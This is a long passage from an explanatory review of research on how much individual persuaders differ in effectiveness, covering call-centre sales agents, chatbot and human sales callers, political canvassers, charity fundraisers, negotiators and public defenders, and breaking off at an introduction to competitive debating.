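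Inexperience doesn't explain the gap. Sandvik and colleagues found an equally wide spread among agents who had been with the company longer than the median. Even the newest agents on the sales floor had reached a revenue threshold as trainees, and the company usually dismissed trainees who didn't.

Revenue per call measures more than persuasion, though. The most successful agents knew which products to bundle and which add-ons to offer, and they could suggest an alternative when a caller didn't qualify for a promotion. When the researchers asked agents what made top sellers successful, 32% credited their ability to find out and respond to what customers needed, 29% a better sales process, and 29% product knowledge. A seller who remembers to mention a cheaper package helps produce the sale, but perhaps without changing the customer's mind.

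In the groups that later had structured meetings, agents with below-median records averaged $43 per call, and those with above-median records averaged $70. People who call a sales line often already want to buy, so the stronger agents may be further ahead in persuasive effect than these figures suggest.

### How far sales skill transfers to colleagues

Sandvik and colleagues also tested whether weaker sellers could learn what stronger ones knew. They paired 653 agents at random within each treatment group, division and office, and ran different versions of the pairing for four weeks:

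- Some pairs held structured meetings. Each agent filled in a worksheet about recent calls, asked the partner for advice and wrote it down, and could later join the partner for a free lunch.
- Some pairs competed for prizes worth about $50, which went to the pair with the largest percentage gain in joint revenue per call.
- Some pairs had both the meetings and the prizes.
- A control group had partners and saw their joint results, but had no meetings or prizes.

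Revenue per call rose by 24% with structured meetings and by 13% with prizes, relative to the control group. Once the four weeks were over, agents who had only competed for prizes fell back to the control group's level, while those who had held meetings still sold about 20% more over the following 20 weeks. The prizes probably made agents try harder for a while, whereas agents who held meetings seem to have learned something from them.

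Agents often wrote down simple advice from their partners, such as quoting a price that already included the add-ons, holding back discounts until the caller had revealed what they needed, or giving the full price first and then pointing out the sign-up special. About 80% of the completed worksheets contained practical advice of this kind. Agents who recorded such advice later sold more than those who recorded only encouragement, though the researchers didn't randomise what partners said to each other.

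The gains depended heavily on the partner. Below-median agents who met with above-median partners were still earning about $22 more per call after the experiment, or 82% of the original $26 gap between the two groups. Those paired with other below-median agents gained about $8, or 30% of the gap. Both kinds of pair did the same exercises, so reflecting on calls or enjoying a free lunch can't easily explain the difference.

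These effects are very large for a few conversations, and there are reasons for caution. The researchers assigned treatments by sales manager, so the experiment compared 52 teams rather than 653 independent people, and the 82% comes from a subgroup. The abstract of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version gives a more conservative figure for the average gain from structured meetings, "exceeding 15%", and again reports that the gains lasted at least 20 weeks.

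The 82% compares a typical seller in the better half of the sales force with a typical one in the weaker half, so it doesn't mean that ordinary sellers became top sellers. Sales became more equal mainly because the weakest agents improved. This suggests that much of the gap in the lower and middle parts of the distribution comes from techniques that people can copy. The experiment doesn't show what separates the top few agents from the good ones.

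Some of the agents surveyed felt intimidated about asking for advice, which may help explain why techniques that seem so easy to pass on hadn't already spread. Almost all of them could name three top sellers at their site, and they expected advice to help them. Auction houses may have a similar problem. Lacetera and colleagues take the lasting differences between professional auctioneers as a sign that their employers haven't found a way to spread what the best ones do.

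### Novices, competent sellers and stars

The largest gap in telephone selling comes from comparing proficient workers with beginners. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers came from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher. Chatbots that didn't disclose they were chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones, which implies that proficient workers were also about four times as successful as inexperienced ones.

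A ratio of four could mean 20% against 5%, a gap of 15 percentage points, or 2% against 0.5%, a gap of 1.5. The type of call also matters. Luo and colleagues describe the calls as highly structured, and Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, describe the product as an attractive loan renewal offer. A caller who gets through the script clearly may already achieve most of what anyone could with such an offer, which would leave an exceptional persuader little chance to do better than a proficient one.

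Factors other than skill can also change sales by this much. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchase rates fell by almost 80%, from the level of a proficient worker to slightly below that of an inexperienced one. Customers thought the disclosed bot knew less and had less empathy. Perhaps some of the novices' disadvantage also came from customers deciding early that the caller didn't know much.

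Callers' results may differ more when the request is harder. Choi and colleagues studied calls to borrowers who were late with a repayment to a Chinese lender. Such calls are much less welcome than the offer of a new loan. In a randomised comparison, AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than humans by the fifth day. Luo's chatbots were a different system at a different company, so the two studies are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that an AI that matches proficient humans at an easy pitch may not match them at a difficult one.

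Choi and colleagues also found that borrowers whose first call came from an inexperienced human repaid less at first, but the company kept calling, and the shortfall mostly disappeared within a few days. A fourfold gap in the success of single calls could therefore shrink a lot in a job where several people speak to the same customer.

The gap between novice and competent sellers looks larger than the gap between competent sellers and stars. Competent sellers did about four times as well as novices in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Counting the best of 60 as the star and the average professional as the competent seller, stars did about 1.1 times as well in auctioneers' sale rates and perhaps twice as well in revenue per call. But these ratios come from different companies and use different measures, and stars have more room to pull ahead in revenue than in sale rate. A firm answer would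 require a study in which novices, competent sellers and stars sell the same product to the same kind of customer.

Competent sellers may also have more to learn than their records suggest. In Sandvik and colleagues' experiment, above-median agents who met with other above-median agents later earned about $8 more per call, an 11% improvement.

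## Political and charity canvassers

Canvassers approach people who haven't asked to hear from them, so a canvasser's results should depend more on persuasion than a sales-line agent's do. Campaigns can send canvassers to randomly chosen areas and give some households a neutral message, so researchers can isolate the persuasive effect.

### The British Columbia referendum

In May 2009, voters in the Canadian province of British Columbia decided whether to replace first-past-the-post elections with the single transferable vote, in which each district elects several members. *The Elements of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment that Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson ran with the Yes campaign. They planned for 24 canvassers to work for nine days, each visiting 12 households a day in a randomly assigned voting area.

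Each household was also randomly assigned a message. Some households learned only that a referendum would take place. Others heard that the new system would be fairer, or that it would give voters more choice and make politicians more accountable. Some received a flyer with an endorsement from one of four public figures, with or without one of these arguments. Two to four days later, interviewers who didn't know which message a household had received asked people how they intended to vote.

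Of the 478 people who answered, 42% said Yes, 21% said No and the rest didn't know. The campaign raised Yes intentions by about 10 percentage points compared with the neutral message (95% confidence interval: 2 to 18 points).

Dewan and colleagues found little or no evidence that some canvassers persuade better than others once the message is fixed. They averaged the answers by canvasser and area, and the canvasser's identity explained about 3% of the variance in Yes intentions, or 5% when they counted only households that had heard one of the two arguments. If all the canvassers had been equally persuasive, chance would have produced differences at least this large 23% of the time in the first comparison and 15% in the second.

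### How large a spread the experiment could have missed

The experiment was probably too small to detect realistic differences, which would make its near-zero result uninformative. The campaign struggled to find enough canvassers, and they reached only 1,044 of the planned 2,592 households. Interviewers could locate 941 of these, but at many of them nobody was home after repeated visits, or the person refused to answer. The researchers obtained voting intentions from 18% of the planned households.

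About 356 of the 478 answers came from people who had heard more than the neutral message. If 24 canvassers shared these equally, each would have about 15. The standard error of each canvasser's share of Yes answers would then be about 13 points, which is larger than the effect of the whole campaign.

Dewan and colleagues used a simulation to check how much variation between canvassers they could have missed. They assumed that canvassers' effects followed a bell curve and calculated how often different standard deviations would produce a result as weak as theirs. Such a result was reasonably likely if the standard deviation was below about 20 points, and extremely unlikely if it was above about 25. They also considered a simpler case in which half the canvassers are effective and half are ineffective. If the two halves differed by 25 points (a standard deviation of 12.5), a result as weak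 as theirs would occur about half the time.

A standard deviation of 12.5 points would be larger than the average effect of 10 points. If canvassers' effects followed a bell curve, the best of 24 would raise support by about 34 points, more than three times the average, and about one in five would reduce support. Such a wide spread seems implausible for trained people reading similar scripts, but the experiment can't rule it out.

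Even a 3% canvasser share may reflect sizeable differences between canvassers. If each average in the analysis came from four answers, chance would give those averages a standard deviation of about 25 points, and a 3% share would mean a spread of about 4 points between canvassers. The best of the 24 would then raise support by about 18 points, nearly twice the average. The data fit this scenario about as well as they fit no difference between canvassers.

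The canvassers in the experiment were probably also more alike than canvassers in general. They all attended the same training and followed scripts for each message, although the campaign encouraged them to keep their usual style. They reported departing from the plan in fewer than 5% of visits. According to an earlier draft by Dewan and colleagues (2010), the campaign chose people it thought would be effective, so the weakest persuaders may never have taken part.

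The canvassers also worked in pairs, which the original design did not include. Dewan and colleagues say this increased the number of combinations of canvasser and area, which suggests partners divided the doors between them. If they knocked together instead, each household would have responded to both partners, and a true spread of 10 points between individuals would have looked like 7.

The most important limit on this result is that canvassers had to follow scripts. A good persuader might succeed by noticing that a voter cares about local representation and dropping the argument about fairness, but these canvassers could not do this. Dewan and colleagues acknowledge that effective leaders may be effective because they pick the right message. The result is therefore mostly about delivery and does not show how much people differ in persuasiveness when they can choose what to say.

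### Discussion leaders in São Tomé

An earlier experiment found strong evidence to the contrary. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national public consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa. They randomly assigned leaders to discussion groups and found that the leader's identity often predicted up to half of the variation in groups' conclusions. The leaders weren't well known in the communities where they worked, so fame can't easily explain the result.

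To compare the two experiments, Dewan and colleagues reanalyzed nine yes-or-no outcomes from São Tomé and estimated that the standard deviation between leaders averaged 34 points. They also say seven of the nine values were above 50 points, which is impossible if the average is 34. The average looks more believable, because a standard deviation of about 35 points would account for half the variance of an evenly split yes-or-no outcome. The British Columbia experiment would almost certainly have detected a spread that large, so the two results differ by more than chance.

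The most obvious explanation is that the São Tomé leaders had no script. They may have argued for different policies because their own preferences differed, as Humphreys and his colleagues acknowledged. In that case, a large leader effect doesn't require large differences in skill. If every leader can move a group by 20 points, but half argue for a policy and half against it, the two sets of groups will end up 40 points apart even though the leaders are equally persuasive.

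A meeting leader also has more ways to influence the outcome than a doorstep canvasser, such as deciding who speaks, when to move on and how to sum up. The group may then appear to support a policy that many members privately doubt. Members also influence each other, so a leader who wins over two confident speakers early may persuade the rest of the group too.

Dewan and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the São Tomé leaders were much better educated than the people they led. But among the less educated voters in their Canadian study, canvasser identity explained none of the variance. That subgroup was small, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

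A nationwide experiment in Tanzania suggests that leaders don't typically have large effects on group discussions. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a representative sample of voters to discuss, in small groups and with experts, what the country should do with its natural gas revenues. The discussions changed opinions on several policies, but there was no evidence that the facilitators affected the results. The São Tomé results show that who leads a discussion can matter a great deal, though they are poor evidence that some people are far more persuasive than others when arguing for the same thing.

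### Shared age, sex and race

Campaigns sometimes match canvassers to similar voters, on the theory that people trust others who resemble them. A competing theory holds that listeners rely on such surface cues mainly when they aren't thinking hard, and that a conversation makes them think because they have to respond.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, using data from eight American experiments with 6,139 observations. In six of them, canvassers went door to door to change attitudes on transgender rights, immigration or abortion. The other two paired Democrats and Republicans for video calls meant to reduce hostility between the parties. Conversation partners were matched at random or nearly so.

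In the canvassing experiments, the average conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations. When the canvasser and voter were of the same race, the effect was larger by only 0.007, with a standard error of 0.028. Being of the same sex or within fifteen years of each other in age didn't reliably help either. Before seeing these results, 80% of the academics and campaign professionals in a small survey expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race.

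Matching canvassers by race does not appear to pay for itself. The upper end of the confidence interval for its effect is 0.06, well below the 0.10 that Broockman and colleagues calculate would cover the cost. The interval rules out a doubling of effectiveness but not a moderate advantage, because adding 0.06 to an unmatched canvasser's effect of 0.10 would make a matched canvasser 1.6 times as effective. The estimates for people who match on several traits at once are much less certain because such pairs were rare.

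These experiments suggest that being sent to people like themselves probably isn't why the best canvassers do better. They don't measure how much individual canvassers differ. Someone who persuades everyone unusually well would do so with matched and unmatched voters alike, so the comparison would show no effect of matching.

### Small average effects and the ratio of best to average

The 10-point effect in British Columbia is unusually large for a political campaign. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. They estimate that personal contact, such as a visit or phone call, in the last two months before an American general election shifts the vote by 0.58 points, with an interval of −0.50 to 1.66. For all kinds of contact and advertising in the earlier studies,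 their best guess is that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800.

Kalla and Broockman argue that voters in general elections can rely on party labels and have already heard most of what a canvasser could tell them. Persuasion is easier when voters have no party label to follow. On ballot measures, which resemble the British Columbia referendum, campaigns shifted votes by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). Most of those estimates come from mail rather than conversations.

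Their own experiments show how much the setting matters even when the persuaders belong to the same organisation. They worked with a national canvassing group whose staff wrote all the scripts:

| Election | Soon after the visit | Near or after election day |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia mayoral primary, 2015 | 11 points | 9 points |
| Washington state special election, 2015 | 6 points | 2 points |
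| Ohio Senate race, visits in August and September 2016 | 6 points | 0 points |

(The last two rows convert the published standard deviations into approximate points.) The later Philadelphia and Washington estimates are too noisy to distinguish from zero. Six estimates measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign averaged about zero. The group was probably better than most, since its canvassing in North Carolina raised turnout by 43% more than earlier studies would predict. Its canvassers presumably didn't lose their skill between the summer and November, so a canvasser's measured effect seems to depend heavily on the election and on when the follow-up survey takes place.

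Such small averages make it hard to interpret a ratio of best to average. Suppose canvassers' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point in every kind of campaign. The best of 100 canvassers would then always be about 2.5 points ahead of the average, but the ratio would vary enormously:

| Average effect | Best of 100 | Best ÷ average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points (British Columbia) | 12.5 points | 1.25 |
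| 3.2 points (ballot measures) | 5.7 points | 1.8 |
| 0.58 points (general elections, personal contact) | 3.1 points | 5.3 |
| −0.50 points (low end of the general-election interval) | 2.0 points | no meaningful ratio |

A canvasser could be five times as persuasive as the average and still persuade only three voters in a hundred. For canvassing, the difference in percentage points is therefore more informative than the ratio.

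It is also possible that skill multiplies whatever effect the campaign has. If the best canvasser is always twice as effective as the average one, their lead would be 10 points in British Columbia but only about half a point in a general election. We can't tell from these studies which pattern is closer to the truth. Kalla and Broockman found no more variation between general-election studies than chance would produce, but each study's result is an average across its canvassers, so differences between strong and weak ones would largely cancel out.

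Finding the best canvasser directly would take a very large experiment. Measuring one canvasser's effect on an evenly divided vote with a standard error of 1 percentage point would require about 10,000 people, half hearing the message and half hearing a neutral one. Surveying people beforehand, as Kalla and Broockman did, reduces that number, but it would still be large for a single canvasser.

There is some evidence that candidates are unusually persuasive when they canvass in person. In one general-election study in Kalla and Broockman's collection, visits from the candidate raised support by about 21 points, with an interval from near zero to 41. In one primary, they raised it by 42 points, compared with 18 for other canvassers, but the interval ran from 5 to 80. Even if these effects are real, they may have little to do with skill at persuasion, because a candidate's visit also gives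 voters a chance to meet the person on the ballot.

### Getting the door opened

Canvassers can't persuade people who don't answer the door, so their effect per household approached is the share of households reached multiplied by the effect on each person reached. A canvasser who reaches half the doors and moves those people by 4 points achieves as much as one who reaches a quarter of the doors and moves them by 8, though the second is twice as persuasive in conversation.

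The political experiments mostly measure how canvassers affect people who answer the door. In British Columbia, canvassers who found nobody home went on to the next house. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers used treatment and neutral scripts that began with the same words and diverged only after the voter had identified themselves. Both groups therefore contained the same kind of people, those who answer the door and talk.

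Differences in who answers the door can still distort comparisons between canvassers. If a friendly-looking canvasser gets reluctant people to open the door, that canvasser may face people who are harder to persuade and so look less persuasive. Broockman and colleagues checked for a version of this problem where they had records of failed visits, and found that people were about as likely to open the door to canvassers who resembled them as to those who didn't.

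The total a charity fundraiser collects depends on how many people open the door, what share of them give, and how much they give. Suppose one fundraiser knocks on 100 doors, 40 open, 25% of those people give, and the average gift is $20, for a total of $200. Another also knocks on 100 doors, but 50 open, 30% of those people give, and the average gift is $24, for a total of $360. The second fundraiser raises 80% more money overall, but only 44% more per open door.

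The share of people who donate at the door is close to the canvasser's persuasive effect, because almost nobody gives cash to a stranger who hasn't asked for it. It overstates the effect if some donors would otherwise have given to the same charity later.

Landry, Lange and colleagues (2006) approached nearly 5,000 households for *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Charity* and randomly varied how they asked for money. Offering donors a place in a lottery raised more than simply asking for a contribution. Landry and colleagues reported in their 2005 working paper that a one-standard-deviation increase in a female solicitor's physical attractiveness raised gifts by about as much as switching from a plain request to a lottery.

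The person at the door can make a substantial difference to donations, but canvasser effects in British Columbia were weak. One reason may be that donors respond on the spot to the person in front of them, whereas the voters answered a different person's questions days later. People may also give because they feel uncomfortable refusing. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure*, based on a 2008 fundraising drive that approached 7,668 households near Chicago, treats that discomfort as a possible motive alongside the wish to help. A fundraiser who is hard to refuse changes what people do, but perhaps not what they think of the charity. Attractiveness is also different from skill with words, and colleagues can't learn it from a worksheet the way the call-centre agents learned sales techniques.

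*Is a Donor in Hand Better than Two in the Bush?*, a follow-up experiment by Landry, Lange and colleagues, found that previous donors were more likely to give, and gave more, than people asked for the first time. A fundraiser who gets a street full of previous donors has much the same advantage as a seller who inherits good accounts. To compare fundraisers fairly, a charity would need to assign streets at random and record every knock, including knocks nobody answered.

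## Negotiators

In a negotiation, both sides try to persuade, so each person's result depends partly on the opponent. This makes skill harder to measure than in charity canvassing, where the people who answer the door rarely try to talk the canvasser into anything. For decades, most researchers believed that who was negotiating made little difference.

### The older consensus

Thompson reviewed the field in 1990 and concluded that personality and other individual differences seemed to play a minimal role in bargaining. *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) traces this consensus to an early narrative review that had limited data.

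The early results also contradicted each other. Barry and Friedman's *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* describes 16 experiments on whether authoritarian people bargain differently. Nine found a link and seven didn't. People who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, got better deals than other people in one study from the 1980s and worse deals in another. Many of the early experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate, which gives them little chance to show skill at making offers.

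These studies looked for skill indirectly, by testing whether a personality trait predicted results. That works only if the researchers pick the right trait, and even then a single negotiation is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose skill explains 23% of the variance in the result of one negotiation (a correlation of 0.48), and a trait correlates with skill at 0.3. If the trait affects the result only through skill, it correlates with the result at 0.14. A study would need about 380 negotiators to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

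### Separating the two negotiators

In 2008, Hillary Anger Elfenbein, who studies organisational behaviour, and her colleagues measured consistency directly. Each person negotiated with several partners, so the researchers could split every result into parts:

result = group average + what the negotiator brings + what the partner brings + what is peculiar to the pair (including chance)

Suppose Anna gets 62, 48 and 58 points against three partners, and other people average 55, 43 and 52 against the same three. She scores 7, 5 and 6 points more than they do, so she adds about 6 points to her own result in a negotiation. The remaining differences of a point or so come from the particular pairing or from luck.

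The participants were business students doing a "mixed-motive" exercise, in which the two sides competed for points but could also find deals that gave both of them more. Individual differences explained 46% of the variance in the points people earned and 19% of the variance in how they felt about the negotiation.

We can convert the 46% into money to see how much more a good negotiator earns. Suppose a seller won't accept less than $400 for a table and a buyer won't pay more than $600. The average price is $500, which gives the seller a gain of $100, and the standard deviation of prices is $40. If the seller accounts for 46% of the variance in price, the standard deviation between sellers is √0.46 × $40, or about $27.

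That may overstate the seller's effect, because buyers differ from one another too. In a haggle over price, one side's gain is the other's loss, so if buyers and sellers vary equally in skill, they contribute equally to the variance. If the 46% covers both people, each contributes 23%.

| Share of variance from the seller | Spread between sellers | Gain of an average seller | One standard deviation above | Two standard deviations above |
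|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | $27 | $100 | $127 | $154 |
| 23% | $19 | $100 | $119 | $138 |

A seller two standard deviations above the mean gains about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much as the average seller. The ratio would be higher if prices varied more. If every price between $400 and $600 were equally likely, the standard deviation of prices would be $58, and with a 46% share of the variance, the same seller would gain $178, compared with $100 for the average seller.

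### How much depends on the pair

When each pair meets only once, researchers can't tell whether an unusual result came from the pairing or from luck. Repeating the negotiation doesn't solve this, because the first meeting affects how people behave in the second. *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, 2018) used twins as stand-ins for each other to avoid this problem.

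For Washington University in St. Louis' *Twin peeks* (2018), researchers recruited 124 pairs of twins at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. They took four pairs at a time and split each pair between two tents. In each tent, two people sold fictional furniture to the other two. Whenever two people haggled in one tent, their twins haggled with each other in the other. Participants won between $1 and $20 depending on how well they did. 5% of the negotiations ended without a deal.

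If both twins did well against everyone, the researchers could credit something the twins shared. If both did unusually well against one pair of opponents, the match between the two pairs probably mattered. In these data, the match explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did, but individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in subjective results as the match did.

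This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2008 result, because a 46% share for individuals leaves 54% for pairings and chance. The twins also only haggled over furniture, whereas the students could look for deals that helped both sides. The twin method misses any skill that only one twin has. It probably misses even more of the effect of a particular pairing, which reappears only if the negotiators on both sides resemble their twins.

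Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, suggests that how negotiators are paired could matter because they form expectations of each other, copy or complement each other's behaviour, and respond differently to the same behaviour. A threat might win a concession from one person and end the talks with another. "Maybe there is no one best negotiator," Elfenbein told her university.

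An exceptional negotiator could therefore lose individual deals and still come out ahead over a career. Suppose the standard deviation is $18 between sellers and $20 for the effect of how well a seller and buyer are matched. A seller one standard deviation above the mean who meets a buyer one standard deviation worse than a typical match does $2 worse than average. Over 50 different buyers, the good and bad matches mostly cancel out, and they typically shift the seller's average by about $3.

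### What good negotiators have in common

Sharma and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence (skill at recognising and handling emotions) and many personality traits predicted negotiation outcomes. Of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to summarise personality, only conscientiousness predicted none of the outcomes.

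Each trait had four chances to predict an outcome, since the meta-analysis covered four: a negotiator's own economic gain, the joint gain, and how each side felt afterwards. Even so, if none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, we would expect only about one of the five to predict any outcome at the usual 5% level. Four did, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that the older consensus was wrong, though it doesn't show that any one trait gives a negotiator a large advantage.

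Negotiators also tend to behave the same way with different partners. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) found this in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, where negotiators in groups of four took turns bargaining with each other. Consistent behaviour doesn't imply consistent success, because a negotiator can make the same mistake with every partner.

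Barry and Friedman found that extraverted and agreeable people did worse when haggling over a fixed sum, perhaps because they paid more attention to the other person and less to their own goals. The disadvantage was greater among people who hadn't set a high target. If this is right, an ordinary negotiator might close some of the gap with the best negotiators by aiming higher.

Most of this evidence comes from students and volunteers playing for small stakes, but Sharma and colleagues found stronger effects in field data than in laboratory studies. *Driving a Bargain* (2024, slides) measures skill outside the laboratory by comparing what managers paid for their own cars with what other people paid for the same model, year and mileage at the same dealership in the same month. Some managers consistently got better prices, and they also tended to do better in property deals and to obtain higher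 reimbursement rates for identical medical procedures at work. Skill may explain some of this, but better negotiators may also work for organisations with more bargaining power. The measure was also related to wealth at birth, so it may reflect advantages other than skill.

### Claiming a larger share and enlarging the total

So far we've mostly treated negotiation as dividing a fixed sum, which researchers call distributive bargaining. Many negotiations are also partly integrative, meaning the two sides can increase the total by trading things they value differently.

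Suppose an employer and a job candidate are negotiating the salary and the start date. The candidate values getting their preferred salary at 80 points and their preferred date at 20, while the employer's values are 20 and 80. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If the candidate gets their preferred salary and the employer gets its preferred date, each gets 80, which raises the total from 100 to 160 and leaves both better off.

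Negotiators who are good at creating value aren't always good at claiming it. Barry and Friedman found that cognitive ability made no difference to haggling over a fixed sum but clearly helped pairs reach better joint outcomes. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, the more intelligent participants in the 2008 study created more value than others but claimed a slightly smaller share of it, so their own results weren't significantly better. For example, a negotiator who takes 45.5% of 110 points gets about 50, the same as one who takes half of 100.

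A ranking by personal gain will therefore miss some people who are very good at finding agreements. It isn't clear how much of that ability is persuasion, because finding a good trade takes questions, honest answers and some arithmetic. The other side may need little convincing to accept a deal that makes it better off. Claiming a larger share is closer to persuasion, because it usually involves changing what the other side thinks you would accept.

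### How the bargaining range caps the gain

A seller's reservation price is the lowest price they will accept, and a buyer's is the highest they will pay. The gap between the two is the bargaining range, and any deal both sides would accept falls within it. In the furniture example, the range is $200. If the average seller gets half of it, even a perfect seller can gain only twice as much.

As with success rates in sales, this cap rules out a heavy tail in the share of the range that negotiators win, but not in the amount of money. In the example, a seller one standard deviation above the mean gains an extra 10% to 14% of the range. That is about $19 to $27 on the sale of a table, but it would be $10 million to $14 million on the sale of a company with a range of $100 million. A firm could therefore sensibly pay a very large fee for a negotiator who is only moderately better than the alternatives.

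Trying to take the whole range also risks making the other side walk away. A negotiator who accepts half the range and fails to reach a deal 5% of the time gets 47.5% of the range on average. One who holds out for 60% averages less than 47.5% if more than about a fifth of the negotiations fail.

Negotiators can best get around the cap by changing the range itself. If the seller convinces the buyer that the table is a valuable antique, the buyer's limit might rise from $600 to $900. Experiments usually leave little room for this kind of persuasion because the instructions tell participants what the goods or points are worth to them. Negotiators outside the laboratory can also look for a better alternative offer, which raises the minimum they need to accept. The laboratory results may therefore understate how far a very good negotiator can outperform an average one.

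*In Search of Master Negotiators* (Smolinski, 2023) reports that scholars have no generally accepted way to score negotiation performance in competitions or classrooms. Competition results may therefore be an unreliable way to identify exceptional negotiators.

### Public defenders with randomly assigned cases

Criminal defence provides a field test of professional negotiators in high-stakes cases. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, often after the defence lawyer and the prosecutor bargain over the charge or the sentence. Some courts and public defender offices assign cases roughly at random, so their lawyers represent comparable clients.

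Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, studied 76 public defenders in Las Vegas who handled 11,866 felony cases. Team chiefs assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance, and the court filled those dates with cases as they came in. The same lawyer kept each case until it ended. The defendants' age, sex and race differed between lawyers no more than chance would produce.

About 39% of defendants went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of lawyers at the 90th percentile than for clients of those at the 10th. Abrams and Yoon didn't apply shrinkage, so this gap includes luck, but their test of whether the lawyers differed allows a rough correction. The variance between lawyers was about 2.5 times what chance alone would produce, which suggests that roughly 60% of it reflected real differences. Correcting for luck reduces the gap to about 11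 points and the standard deviation between lawyers to about 4 points. If skill follows a bell curve, about 29% of the clients of the best of the 76 lawyers would go to jail or prison.

The gap in sentence length is larger but less certain. Abrams and Yoon report that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of lawyers cuts the expected sentence by 5.8 months, or 82% of the average. (Their introduction gives 1.2 months, probably by mistake, since that is their estimate for the effect of ten years' experience.) A later version, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (Abrams and Yoon, 2008), puts the gap at 5.3 months, or 74%.

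Luck probably accounts for much of this too. Sentences had a standard deviation of 21.9 months, and each lawyer handled about 156 cases on average, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 4.5 months between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Removing this noise from the 5.8-month gap leaves about 3.7 months, or half the average sentence. The estimate is rough because a few very long sentences can strongly affect a lawyer's average.

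A newer study found a smaller spread for less serious charges. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, examined 180 court-appointed lawyers in the Texas county that includes Austin. A rotating list assigned them to misdemeanour cases, and 53% of the charges were dismissed. A lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised that rate by 2.4 percentage points. If the lawyers' effects follow a bell curve, the best of the 180 would be about 6.5 points above average. That lead is not much larger than the best car auctioneer's.

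The two studies had opposite results on experience. In Las Vegas, ten more years in the office was associated with sentences about 17% shorter, while in Texas the better lawyers tended to be less experienced. Neither study found that graduates of top law schools got better results. Clients who choose a lawyer by reputation or credentials may therefore struggle to find the best one.

Since 1993, Philadelphia has sent every fifth murder case to its public defenders and the rest to private lawyers appointed by the court (Innocence Project, *New Report on Indigent Defense Examines Philadelphia Homicide Verdicts*, 2013). *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that, compared with the appointed lawyers, the public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov) compared co-defendants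 in San Francisco and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%.

These effects are large, but they don't measure the spread between individuals. Public defenders and appointed lawyers may differ in pay, support and time for each case as well as in skill. An average lawyer in a well-run office could well get better results than a more skilled negotiator who has no investigator and little time to prepare.

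### How much of the gap comes from plea bargaining

Abrams and Yoon couldn't observe the negotiations, and they don't estimate how much of the spread comes from plea bargaining. The public defender told them that far less than 5% of felony cases went to trial. So even if one lawyer won every trial and another lost every one, trials would directly explain less than 5 points of the gap in their clients' jail and prison rates. Most of the gap must come from what lawyers do before trial or at sentencing.

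A defense lawyer's work includes plea bargaining, but also finding evidence, getting charges dismissed, advising the client and persuading the judge. Some direct evidence suggests that bargaining matters. Among clients who pleaded guilty, 74% pleaded to the original charge, and that rate was 3.7 percentage points lower for lawyers with ten more years of experience. But male lawyers' clients were about 3 percentage points more likely than female lawyers' clients to plead to the original charge, with no clear difference in sentences. Some lawyers may bargain over the charge and others over the punishment, so the charge alone is a poor measure of how well they negotiated.

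Mikdash and colleagues' results also suggest that work done before trial matters, including dealings with prosecutors. The differences between lawyers came mainly from cases with more legal ambiguity, where a prosecutor presumably has more room to change position. If the evidence is overwhelming and the penalty is fixed, even an excellent negotiator may have almost nothing to bargain over.

A lawyer's skill at trial can also affect deals in cases that never reach a jury. A prosecutor who expects to lose to a particular lawyer has reason to offer that lawyer's clients better terms, even if the lawyer isn't especially persuasive in negotiation.

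## Competitive and online debaters

Debaters argue in front of judges or voters, who decide which side did better. Unlike negotiators, debaters don't need to persuade their opponents. Many have long records of wins and losses, but a win shows only that a debater did better than the other side, and a debater can win without changing anyone's mind.

### What a debate result measures

In British Parliamentary debating, a format common at university tournaments, eight speakers each talk for about seven minutes, and judges score the speeches and rank the teams. *DebateBench* (2025) collects these scores and rankings for 256 speeches from 32 debates at prestigious tournaments. The judges assess how well each team argued but don't report whether they now agree with the winners.

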